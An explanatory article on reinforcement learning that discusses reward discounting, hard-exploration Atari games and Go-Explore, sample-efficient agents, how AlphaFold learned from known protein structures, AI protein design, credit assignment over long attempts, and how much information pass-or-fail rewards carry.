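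The other choice was how much weight to give to distant rewards. Reinforcement learners usually multiply a future reward by a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert this into a length of time,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. With γ = 0.9993, H is about three minutes. A reward three minutes away then counts for about 37% of its full value, and a win 45 minutes away for less than a millionth. At that setting, the opening moves are in effect played for gold, health and towers.

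The researchers took an agent trained with the three-minute setting and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against its earlier self kept rising up to the longest settings they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller. At 12 minutes, a win 45 minutes away still counts for about 2% of its value. The agent already played well before this experiment, so the result doesn't show that a beginner would benefit from looking so far ahead.

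AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed at about the same time for the strategy game StarCraft II, relied more on human data. It started with supervised learning from recorded human games, which gave it sensible strategies that might have taken extremely long to find through random play. According to Berner and colleagues, its later training also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as the order of constructing buildings. AlphaStar trained in a league of agents rather than by simple self-play, and some of those agents were trained to beat particular others. It reached professional level.

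### Plenty of attempts, but almost no reward

Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning because they run quickly on a modern computer and display a score. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) puts the usual amount of training at 200 million frames, or 38.5 days of continuous play, and the largest experiments at 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years. With this much training, standard methods beat the average human at most of the games, but not at Montezuma's Revenge.

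In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple with ladders, ropes and deadly skulls. The first points come from a key in the first room, which takes about 70 decisions to reach (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). If a random player had an even chance of choosing a suitable action each time, it would reach the key once in about 10^21 attempts. The true odds are better because many routes work, but later rewards can be hundreds of precise actions apart.

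Attempts at Montezuma's Revenge were as easy to run as attempts at any other Atari game, and researchers ran a great many. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, report that standard methods scored 2,500 points at most and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames, or more than eleven years of play. An average human scores 4,753. A standard tree search could plan inside the game program itself but still scored zero, because there were too many possible situations to search.

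Pitfall was worse because it has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Agents learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start because nothing else they had tried scored better.

One response was to add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best systems of this kind averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, but Ecoffet and colleagues identified two weaknesses. First, an agent may explore half of one maze, wander into another, and later have no reason to return to the first, because the path back is no longer new. Second, agents explore by adding random actions to what they already do. When a promising place lies at the end of a long and precise route, those random actions usually ruin the attempt before the agent gets there.

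Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping a record of every distinct situation it has reached:

1. It shrinks each screen image to a small, coarse grey picture and treats all screens that produce the same picture as one situation, called a *cell*.
2. It chooses a cell from its archive, with a preference for those that seem likely to lead somewhere new.
3. It returns to that cell directly, by restoring a saved state of the game.
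4. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character moves in a consistent direction.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, together with the actions that led to them. If it has found a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

The game gives no points for getting halfway to the key, but Go-Explore saves that progress in its archive, so it has to find only the next short stretch by luck.

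This search produces a recording of actions that would fail if the game behaved even slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a neural network on the best recordings while the game randomly repeats some of its actions. The learner starts near the end of a recording, where it needs only a few more correct actions. As it succeeds, it starts from earlier and earlier points. Beliaev's use of partial solutions in mathematics works similarly.

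In a later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the group tested the method on eleven games that had resisted earlier systems. It beat the average human on all of them. Another system, Agent57, passed human level on every Atari game at about the same time, but under easier test conditions. These are five of Go-Explore's results:

| Game | Best earlier system | Go-Explore | Average human |
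|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −3,660 | −4,336 |

When the researchers defined cells by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. A good description of progress therefore raised the score a lot, even though the reward stayed the same.

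Restoring a saved state is possible only in a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that trains a policy to return to a cell by playing along the earlier route. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge with the same kind of information about position and keys. That is far less than the 1.7 million reached by restoring saved states, but it shows that the method doesn't depend entirely on rewinding the game.

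These games are still hard for agents that learn from a single continuous stream of play, without saved states. Lintunen and Machado tested one such agent, Wayfarer, on ten of the most difficult Atari games. Wayfarer develops its own skills by learning to move between parts of the game that are far apart in time, and it can practise these skills before it earns any points. In Private Eye, one of them reached an important item that takes about 600 correct decisions to get. Wayfarer did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the other agents in the comparison, but still below human level. On Pitfall, none of the agents scored above zero.

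### How much practice do the best systems need?

Most of these results took far more practice than a person would need. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that OpenAI Five and AlphaGo each had the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human play. To encourage methods that need less practice, researchers use the Atari 100k test, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as a professional games tester had before setting the human scores used for comparison.

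Results on this test use a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first to exceed 1 on both the mean and the median. DQN needed 500 times as much play for similar results. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to search, much as AlphaZero searches using the game's rules. It also gets more feedback from each step. The reward is a single number, often zero, but EfficientZero also learns to predict the next situation, which it represents with at least several hundred numbers.

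Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level with BBF, which has no model of the game. BBF uses a larger network than DQN and reuses its experience more, making eight learning updates for every action, where DQN made one for every four actions. It partly resets its network at intervals to avoid fitting its early experience too closely. In OpenAI Five's training, by contrast, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

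| System | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 |

The first three rows come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and the last from *DyMoDreamer* (2025). EfficientZero V2 still had the best result in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

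The newest figures come from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), which combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computing time as a single BBF network. A single network enlarged to about the same total size scored only 0.72, so extra size alone did not make up for limited practice. These scores are not comparable with the table because they average only the middle half of all results. The networks were also updated only twice per action to save computation, which lowers BBF's score.

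A score of 1 is also a modest standard, since it represents a person with two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the average human world record is 1,230 on the same scale. The best agent in that comparison, which had no two-hour limit, averaged 112.

Averages also hide large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human tester on 15 of the 26 games and scored almost 14 times the human level on Breakout, where hitting a brick earns points within seconds. But it scored zero on Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road to earn a point. *DyMoDreamer* notes that random play will almost certainly never achieve this within the test's limit of 100,000 actions. Some systems did learn to cross within that limit, though. Wang and colleagues give BBF's score as 25.5, close to the tester's 29.6.

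The test leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the games it includes as needing no advanced exploration. Yet it includes Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571 after two hours of practice and EfficientZero V2 scored 100. Go-Explore had reached 95,756 on that game, but it played far more and could rewind the simulator.

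## How did AlphaFold succeed without trial and error?

DeepMind trained AlphaFold by supervised learning, on protein structures that biologists had already worked out, but lists of reinforcement learning's successes often include it next to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The confusion is understandable, because all three systems came from DeepMind and work in similar ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) described the company's systems for Go and for proteins as learning a model of an enormous space of possibilities and using it to find a good solution. AlphaFold had no reward to maximize and no need to explore, but like the game-playing systems, it had a precise score and plenty of feedback.

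### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10^300 different shapes, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

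AlphaFold 2 was trained on those structures, which are in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. In each training example, the input was a protein's sequence and the right answer was the position of each atom.

The network also received evidence from evolution. Before each prediction, a program searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to be accompanied by a compensating change in the other, because a mismatch could spoil the shape. Positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even when they are far apart on the chain. Jumper and colleagues assembled one database of 2.2 billion sequences for these searches. Accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improved little beyond about 100.

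The network turns this evidence into a shape in two stages. It first builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates it many times. Some of the updates work on triangles of amino acids, because the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The network then arranges the amino acids in space. They all start at the same point, as unconnected pieces, and the network moves and turns each one. It feeds the result back in and repeats both stages, so later rounds can correct earlier ones.

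### What one solved structure teaches

A predicted protein can have exactly the right shape and still face the wrong way, so comparing raw coordinates would give misleading errors. Jumper and colleagues instead line up the predicted and true structures at one amino acid, measure how far each atom is from its true position, and then repeat this with the structures lined up at every other amino acid. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is

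$$L \;\propto\; \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min(d_{ik},\,d_{\max})$$

Here d_ik is the error in the position of atom i when the structures are lined up at amino acid k. N is the number of amino acids and M the number of atoms. The cap d_max stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total.

Training mostly used stretches of 256 amino acids. Counting only one atom per amino acid, a single example gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 measured errors. Each error also has a direction, so if an atom is too far to the left, the gradient of the loss is used to adjust the network's parameters to move it to the right. By contrast, a player who loses a game of Go after making perhaps 75 moves learns only that something in those moves was not good enough.

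A protein structure can provide far more information than the result of a game. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one shape among 10^300 possibilities takes log₂(10^300), or about 1,000 bits. By this rough count, 100,000 structures contain up to 100 million bits, about five times as much as the results of the 21 million Go games that AlphaZero played in training. The true figure for proteins is much lower, because they resemble one another and the errors within one structure are closely related. AlphaZero also learned from more than results, since its search supplied a target for every move. Even so, the calculation helps explain how AlphaFold could learn from far fewer examples than self-play generates.

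A solved structure also remains a correct training example however often the network trains on it, unlike a game-playing policy's old games, which go out of date as the policy improves. AlphaFold 2's main training stage used about 10 million samples, so the network trained many times on the same proteins, using different stretches of them. This stage took about a week on 128 processor cores and was followed by four days of further training.

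One part of the training does look a little like self-play. Jumper and colleagues found that known structures alone were enough for high accuracy, but they improved the network considerably by adding its own predictions:

1. A trained network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences from a database that contained no structures.
2. The researchers kept the predictions in which the network had high confidence. It could estimate its own accuracy because it had learned to predict its errors on known structures.
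3. They trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank.
4. They gave the new network fewer related sequences for the predicted examples, so it had to reach the same answer from less evidence.

This is still supervised learning, because the network is trained to reproduce each prediction. It also depends on earlier experiments. AlphaZero could start from random play because the rules determined the outcome of every game. AlphaFold had no comparable check on its new predictions, so a network that started with random parameters would only have been trained to repeat its own mistakes.

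### The CASP contests

Researchers can measure progress on this problem unusually well because of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have solved, or soon will, but have not made public. The organisers release only the sequences, so research groups cannot look up the answers. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

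The best-known CASP score, GDT_TS, measures how many amino acids lie close to their true positions when the prediction is laid over the true structure. It is the average of the percentages that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 50%, 80%, 90% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 80. Moving a few more amino acids into place raises the score a little, so the score reflects partial progress toward the goal, which a win-or-loss result does not.

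AlphaFold 2 entered the contest in 2020. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that became public after its training data ended and had no close match in that data. The median error there was 1.46 ångströms, so the system's accuracy was not limited to the contest's proteins. *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about 70% of the contest's targets. A score above 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

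Predicting the structures of single proteins has since become close to routine. In the 2024 contest, the leading entry in CASP's results averaged 87.6 over 84 protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. It scored above 80 on 69 of them and below 50 on one. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting a single domain's overall fold "nearly solved", because the field as a whole missed none of the folds.

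Progress has also slowed, and CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes the 2024 results as suggesting a plateau. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the best teams clearly beat AlphaFold's default settings at predicting complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together. They did so by using better sets of related sequences, modelling only parts of some proteins, and selecting from huge numbers of generated structures.

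According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest contest, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, similarly runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their structures. Ranking first shows only that the team beat its rivals, not whether accuracy has moved past the plateau.

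### Where known structures are scarce

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method from proteins to the other molecules they interact with, including DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The learning method could carry over, but biologists have solved far fewer structures for many of these types of molecule, and the predictions are less accurate.

RNA is the clearest case. CASP's organisers report that in 2024 deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, and that both kinds of method failed badly when no related structure was available. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* uses the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, and counts an RNA's overall layout as correct if the prediction scores above 0.45. The best predictions passed that mark for many single RNA molecules, but rarely for complexes of several RNAs.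 Predictions for complexes of RNA and protein were better where a known structure could serve as a template.

Antibodies are difficult for a related reason. The loops that bind an antibody to its target change quickly within one person's immune system, so the antibody and its target haven't evolved together long enough to leave matching changes in their sequences. The organisers call immune complexes a "major failure area" for current methods and gave them their own category in 2026. They also found that predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when there are few similar examples.

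These molecules could also be inherently harder to predict, so adding data is a better test of whether scarcity matters. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, describes how a group of drug companies trained an open model, OpenFold3, on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures. The resulting model was much more accurate than models trained only on public data, which suggests that missing examples cause at least part of the gap for drug molecules.

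Many proteins change shape as they work, but the Protein Data Bank mostly holds static structures. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the structure most likely to appear in that archive, so it tends to give one shape where a protein has several. For some moving proteins, the score is also less clear because CASP has no complete set of atom positions to compare with. Assessors can check only whether a predicted set of shapes agrees with less detailed measurements.

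### Hassabis's criteria

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, adds that ideally a problem has both data and a simulator.

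| Criterion | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Vast space | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 shapes for a typical protein |
| Clear objective | Win under the rules | Place atoms close to their measured positions |
| Data or simulator | Simulator: a program of the rules can produce any number of games | Data: about 170,000 structures, including repeats of the same protein |

Physics determines how a protein chain folds, so a program could in principle simulate folding by following the forces between the atoms. But Jumper and colleagues point out that such simulations are too slow for even moderately sized proteins, and that accurate enough models of the forces are hard to produce. AlphaFold relied instead on the results of decades of laboratory work.

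AlphaFold 2 learned by reducing the distance between its predicted atom positions and the known ones, so unlike in Go, its score can be calculated only when someone already has the answer. Hassabis suggests that the objective in a natural system might be to minimise free energy, because a protein tends to settle into its lowest-energy shape, but AlphaFold 2 didn't learn this way. A physics program does adjust its finished structures to remove unrealistic bonds and clashes, but this doesn't make them more accurate on the standard measures. During a match, AlphaZero relies on its own network's estimates for most of the positions it examines, but the rules give a definite result whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game. AlphaFold never gets a definite result for a new protein and has only its own estimate of confidence. This is why teams that generate thousands of candidates still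 struggle to pick out the best one.

Two of the three criteria, a clear objective and a supply of data or simulated experience, make learning possible. The third, a vast space, explains why a problem can't be solved by brute force and is worth the trouble, but it doesn't make learning easier. MENACE, the matchbox player of noughts and crosses, learned well in a tiny space. The criteria also don't directly address time. A clear objective can still take ten years to measure, which matters a great deal in medicine.

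### From a shape to a medicine

A computer can compare a predicted structure with a known one in seconds, but a newly designed protein is harder to score. The designer starts with a task, such as attaching to a molecule that helps cancer cells hide from the immune system, and looks for a shape and sequence that will do it. Many proteins might work and no archive records which ones do, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

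In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described such a test. The researchers gave GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model, the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated three-dimensional shapes. A specialised program proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised programs helped choose which designs to make. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a *Nature* news report.

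The results behind that average varied widely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 bound their targets. Eighteen of those bound the immune protein IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA. Changing an existing protein was easier than inventing one. When GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions still bound their target.

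Other systems have had higher success rates. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) by Anthropic's Claude models bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets. BindCraft, a specialised tool that runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse to find a sequence for a desired function, averaged 46%, according to Technology Networks' *An Open-Source AI Platform Helps Accelerate Protein Binder Discovery*. These percentages do not reliably rank the systems because the targets differed. Rates also depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as binding.

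GPT-6's results also show that designing a protein and predicting a structure are separate skills. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives average TM-scores for predicting complete structures from sequences: 0.38 for OpenAI's internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2, a specialised predictor that was one of the programs used to help select designs for the laboratory. Structure prediction therefore works as a fast, partial simulator for protein design, because researchers can use it to reject sequences that would probably fold into the wrong shape before spending money on making them.

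Binding tests would give a reinforcement learner a usable signal. At a pass rate of 11%, a group of 16 designs has about an 84% chance of including at least one success. Laboratories can also test many designs at once. NVIDIA reports testing about a million candidates for 133 targets with several partners. The wait for results is a bigger obstacle than the number of attempts. *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that Twist Bioscience evaluated 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, which is fast for laboratory work. But if each policy update required a three-week wait, 200 updates would take more than eleven years.

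A protein has to do much more than bind its target to become a medicine. It has to reach the right tissue, stay intact long enough to act, and avoid harming the rest of the body. Even a drug that does all this can fail because blocking the target doesn't help against the disease. Developing a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. Early measurements, such as a change in a blood test, give faster feedback but can be misleading.

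Whether a drug helps patients is a fairly clear objective, and the space of possible molecules is vast. But medicine lacks the third item on Hassabis's list. No archive holds 170,000 drugs with their full effects on patients, and no simulator can accurately predict those effects for a new drug. Each trial also gives much less detail than a solved structure. It may show that patients on the drug lived no longer than the others without showing which of many decisions, from the choice of target to the dose, was wrong.

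Hassabis founded a company, Isomorphic Labs, to shorten drug discovery from years to months. Better predictions could bring promising candidates to trials much sooner and spare researchers many failed experiments. But they can't speed up the final measurement in the same way, because a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

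## How much can one attempt teach when the result comes only at the end?

A reinforcement learner that gets its score only at the end has one result for all its decisions, just as a failed drug trial gives one result for thousands of decisions. Like MENACE, a policy gradient method credits every action with the final score and relies on many attempts to average out the errors. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. The learner therefore needs to average over more attempts when each one is longer.

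### Why long attempts give noisier feedback

In the earlier 20-step task, where the final reward was the number of correct steps, a learner needed about 50 attempts per option to identify the better one. In a longer version, each step is still worth one point, but more of the other steps vary at the same time:

| Steps in the task | Typical chance variation from the other steps | Attempts needed per option |
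|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 points | 50 |
| 100 | 5 points | 260 |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 50 points | 26,000 |

The number of attempts needed to judge one step grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each attempt also takes longer. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 therefore multiplies the total play needed by about 2,600.

A policy gradient method judges all the steps at once, but noise builds up in a similar way. Its estimate from one attempt of H steps is

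$$\hat g = (r-\bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t$$

where u_t is the parameter change that would make action t more probable. Every action adds a term to the sum, whether or not it affected the result. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that under simplifying assumptions, the variance from this sum (the average squared size of its random error) grows roughly in proportion to H.

When a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is the product of the chances of surviving each step. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) finds that the sampling needed to estimate this chance grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Rare actions add to the noise in learning, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), because the logarithm in the policy gradient gives them very large updates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, concludes that no single formula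 links noise to the length of an attempt.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) measured the effect of task length in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding an object and cleaning it. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which scores only whole attempts. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that can be done in four steps or fewer, but only 53.5% of those that need more than seven.

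Longer tasks also offer more chances to fail, so this gap doesn't prove that credit assignment was the cause. The researchers found more direct evidence by comparing attempts in which the model took the same action in the same situation. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the updates for these repeated actions conflicted. A correct action became more probable when later steps went well and less probable when they went badly.

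### Discounting and value functions

A discount factor γ, like the one used in OpenAI Five's training, reduces the noise by giving distant rewards less weight. An action then gets little credit or blame for chance events long after it. But it also gets little credit for its own late effects, so the learner will undervalue actions whose rewards come much later, however many attempts it makes.

This kind of systematic error is called *bias*. Schulman and colleagues consider it more harmful than noise, because more attempts can average out noise, but bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

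A value function, often called a *critic* when it trains alongside a policy, offers another way to reduce noise. If V(s) is its estimate for a situation s, the credit for an action can be the change in this estimate, plus any reward r received immediately:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a player loses after three moves in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The critic estimates the chance of winning at 0.5 before the first move, 0.7 after it and 0.6 after the second. Without discounting, the three moves receive +0.2, −0.1 and −0.6. The last move gets most of the blame, and the first gets credit even though the game was lost.

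This is right only if the critic is. If the first move was really a mistake and 0.7 was too optimistic, training will keep reinforcing the mistake. Schulman and colleagues therefore blend the critic's estimates with what actually happened later:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later changes count. In the example, the first move gets 0.2 − 0.1λ − 0.6λ². With λ = 0 this is +0.2, which relies entirely on the critic. With λ = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the final result minus the starting estimate, or −0.5. With λ = 0.5 it is zero.

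In generalized advantage estimation, λ sets how much the estimate of an action's value relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the predictions of a critic, a model trained to predict future reward. Values of λ close to 0 reduce noise but add bias wherever the critic is wrong, while values close to 1 do the opposite. "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports experiments, including teaching simulated two-legged figures to run, in which the best λ was well below the best γ, the discount applied to later rewards. The paper suggests that lowering λ adds much less bias than lowering γ when the critic is reasonably accurate. GRPO, which has no critic, works much like λ = 1, so it avoids a critic's errors but keeps the noise.

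### How many bits does a result carry?

Even a learner with perfect credit assignment could get only so much from a pass-or-fail result. At a pass rate of p, one result carries on average at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. Seeing the right answer, as in supervised learning, carries −log₂ p bits if there is only one right answer.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from pass or fail |
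|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

A pass-or-fail result gives the most information on average when the pass rate is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. If only one attempt in a thousand passes, that success gives 10 bits, but each of the 999 failures gives only about 0.001 bits. Being shown the right answer, by contrast, gives the most information when the learner is least likely to find it.

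The table also shows why early learning is hard. In text training, each tenfold improvement in the pass rate tends to take a similar amount of computation. A learner that starts at one in 100,000 needs four such improvements to reach one in ten, and throughout that range a pass-or-fail result provides less than half a bit of information. Reinforcement learning provides as much information per answer as supervised learning only near the end of training.

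The longer an attempt runs before its result, the less a model can learn per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much a language model can learn from each token it processes. In text training, every token gives the model a right answer, which can carry up to 16 bits of information at first but only about 3 once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one pass-or-fail result. Ord guesses that an agent would use a million tokens per result on a task that takes a person about an hour and a half.

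He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per unit of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. These figures are for a pass rate near one half. At a pass rate of 1%, a model would need about 37 attempts of 10,000 tokens each to get the 3 bits of information that one token of text provides.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Information also differs in value, and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use to a model. He suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but improves it less at others.

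### Few bits, but all about the task

Reinforcement learning can turn a language model's weak skill into a reliable one within tens to thousands of updates, even though by this arithmetic alone it should hardly work. One explanation is that a pass-or-fail result carries information only about success at the task, while most of the information in text has little to do with it. Supervised learning on a worked solution trains the model to reproduce every word, including those that only reflect the author's style, so the few words that matter may have little influence on what it learns.

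In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change reinforcement learning needs. They kept all of a language model's roughly 7.6 billion parameters fixed and added 13 adjustable numbers, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits), that modified its existing connections. They trained these numbers on 7,500 school-level word problems, going through the set three times with four attempts per problem each time. That made 90,000 attempts, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits.

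| Adjustable numbers | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised learning needed at least a million adjustable numbers to work well. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised learning has to store irrelevant details along with useful ones, whereas in reinforcement learning, the reward separates the two over many attempts.

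The gain from 76% may overstate what the model learned. The paper also lists an 88.2% score from earlier work for the same model before this training, so part of the improvement may come from how the questions are presented or how the answers are read. The model may also have seen similar problems during its earlier training on text. The gap between the two training methods is better evidence, because both started from the same model.

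A change of 208 bits can work only if the model can already do most of the task. Nobody could teach a model English this way, because that takes far more information than the rewards could supply. Text training has to provide that knowledge and raise the pass rate high enough for some attempts to succeed. Under this explanation, reinforcement learning does provide little information, and its gains will be concentrated in the tasks that training rewards.

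Rapid gains aren't guaranteed either. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which models diagnose failures in AI training runs and an automatic check gives partial credit. On its harder problems, supervised learning from 1,200 worked examples brought the average score to 0.785, while fifteen GRPO updates raised the original model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen updates is very few, but 60 updates after the supervised stage also produced no detectable gain on familiar types of problem. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, so GRPO probably had few differences to learn from within each group of attempts.

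### Does a longer horizon multiply the cost of training?

The effect of delay on cost became important for forecasts of AI progress. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The formula was

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

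Here F is the computation the model uses per second, P is its number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train it. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Laidlaw and colleagues use the similar term "effective horizon" for a different quantity, how far ahead a planner must search. In Cotra's formula, training with a horizon 1,000 times as long requires 1,000 times as much computation.

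Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three ranges:

| Range | Typical horizon | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 |

She thought long horizons might be necessary for learning new skills as efficiently as people do, because evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. But she gave reasons why H could be much shorter than the task. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be beneficial later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model may also need very few examples of the long-term part of a task. For instance, a simulated creature might need a million one-step examples to learn to walk, but only 100 examples of 10,000 steps each to learn which direction eventually brings a reward. The average horizon would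 be about two steps.

The effective horizon length therefore depends heavily on how training is split between short and long skills. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon length is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

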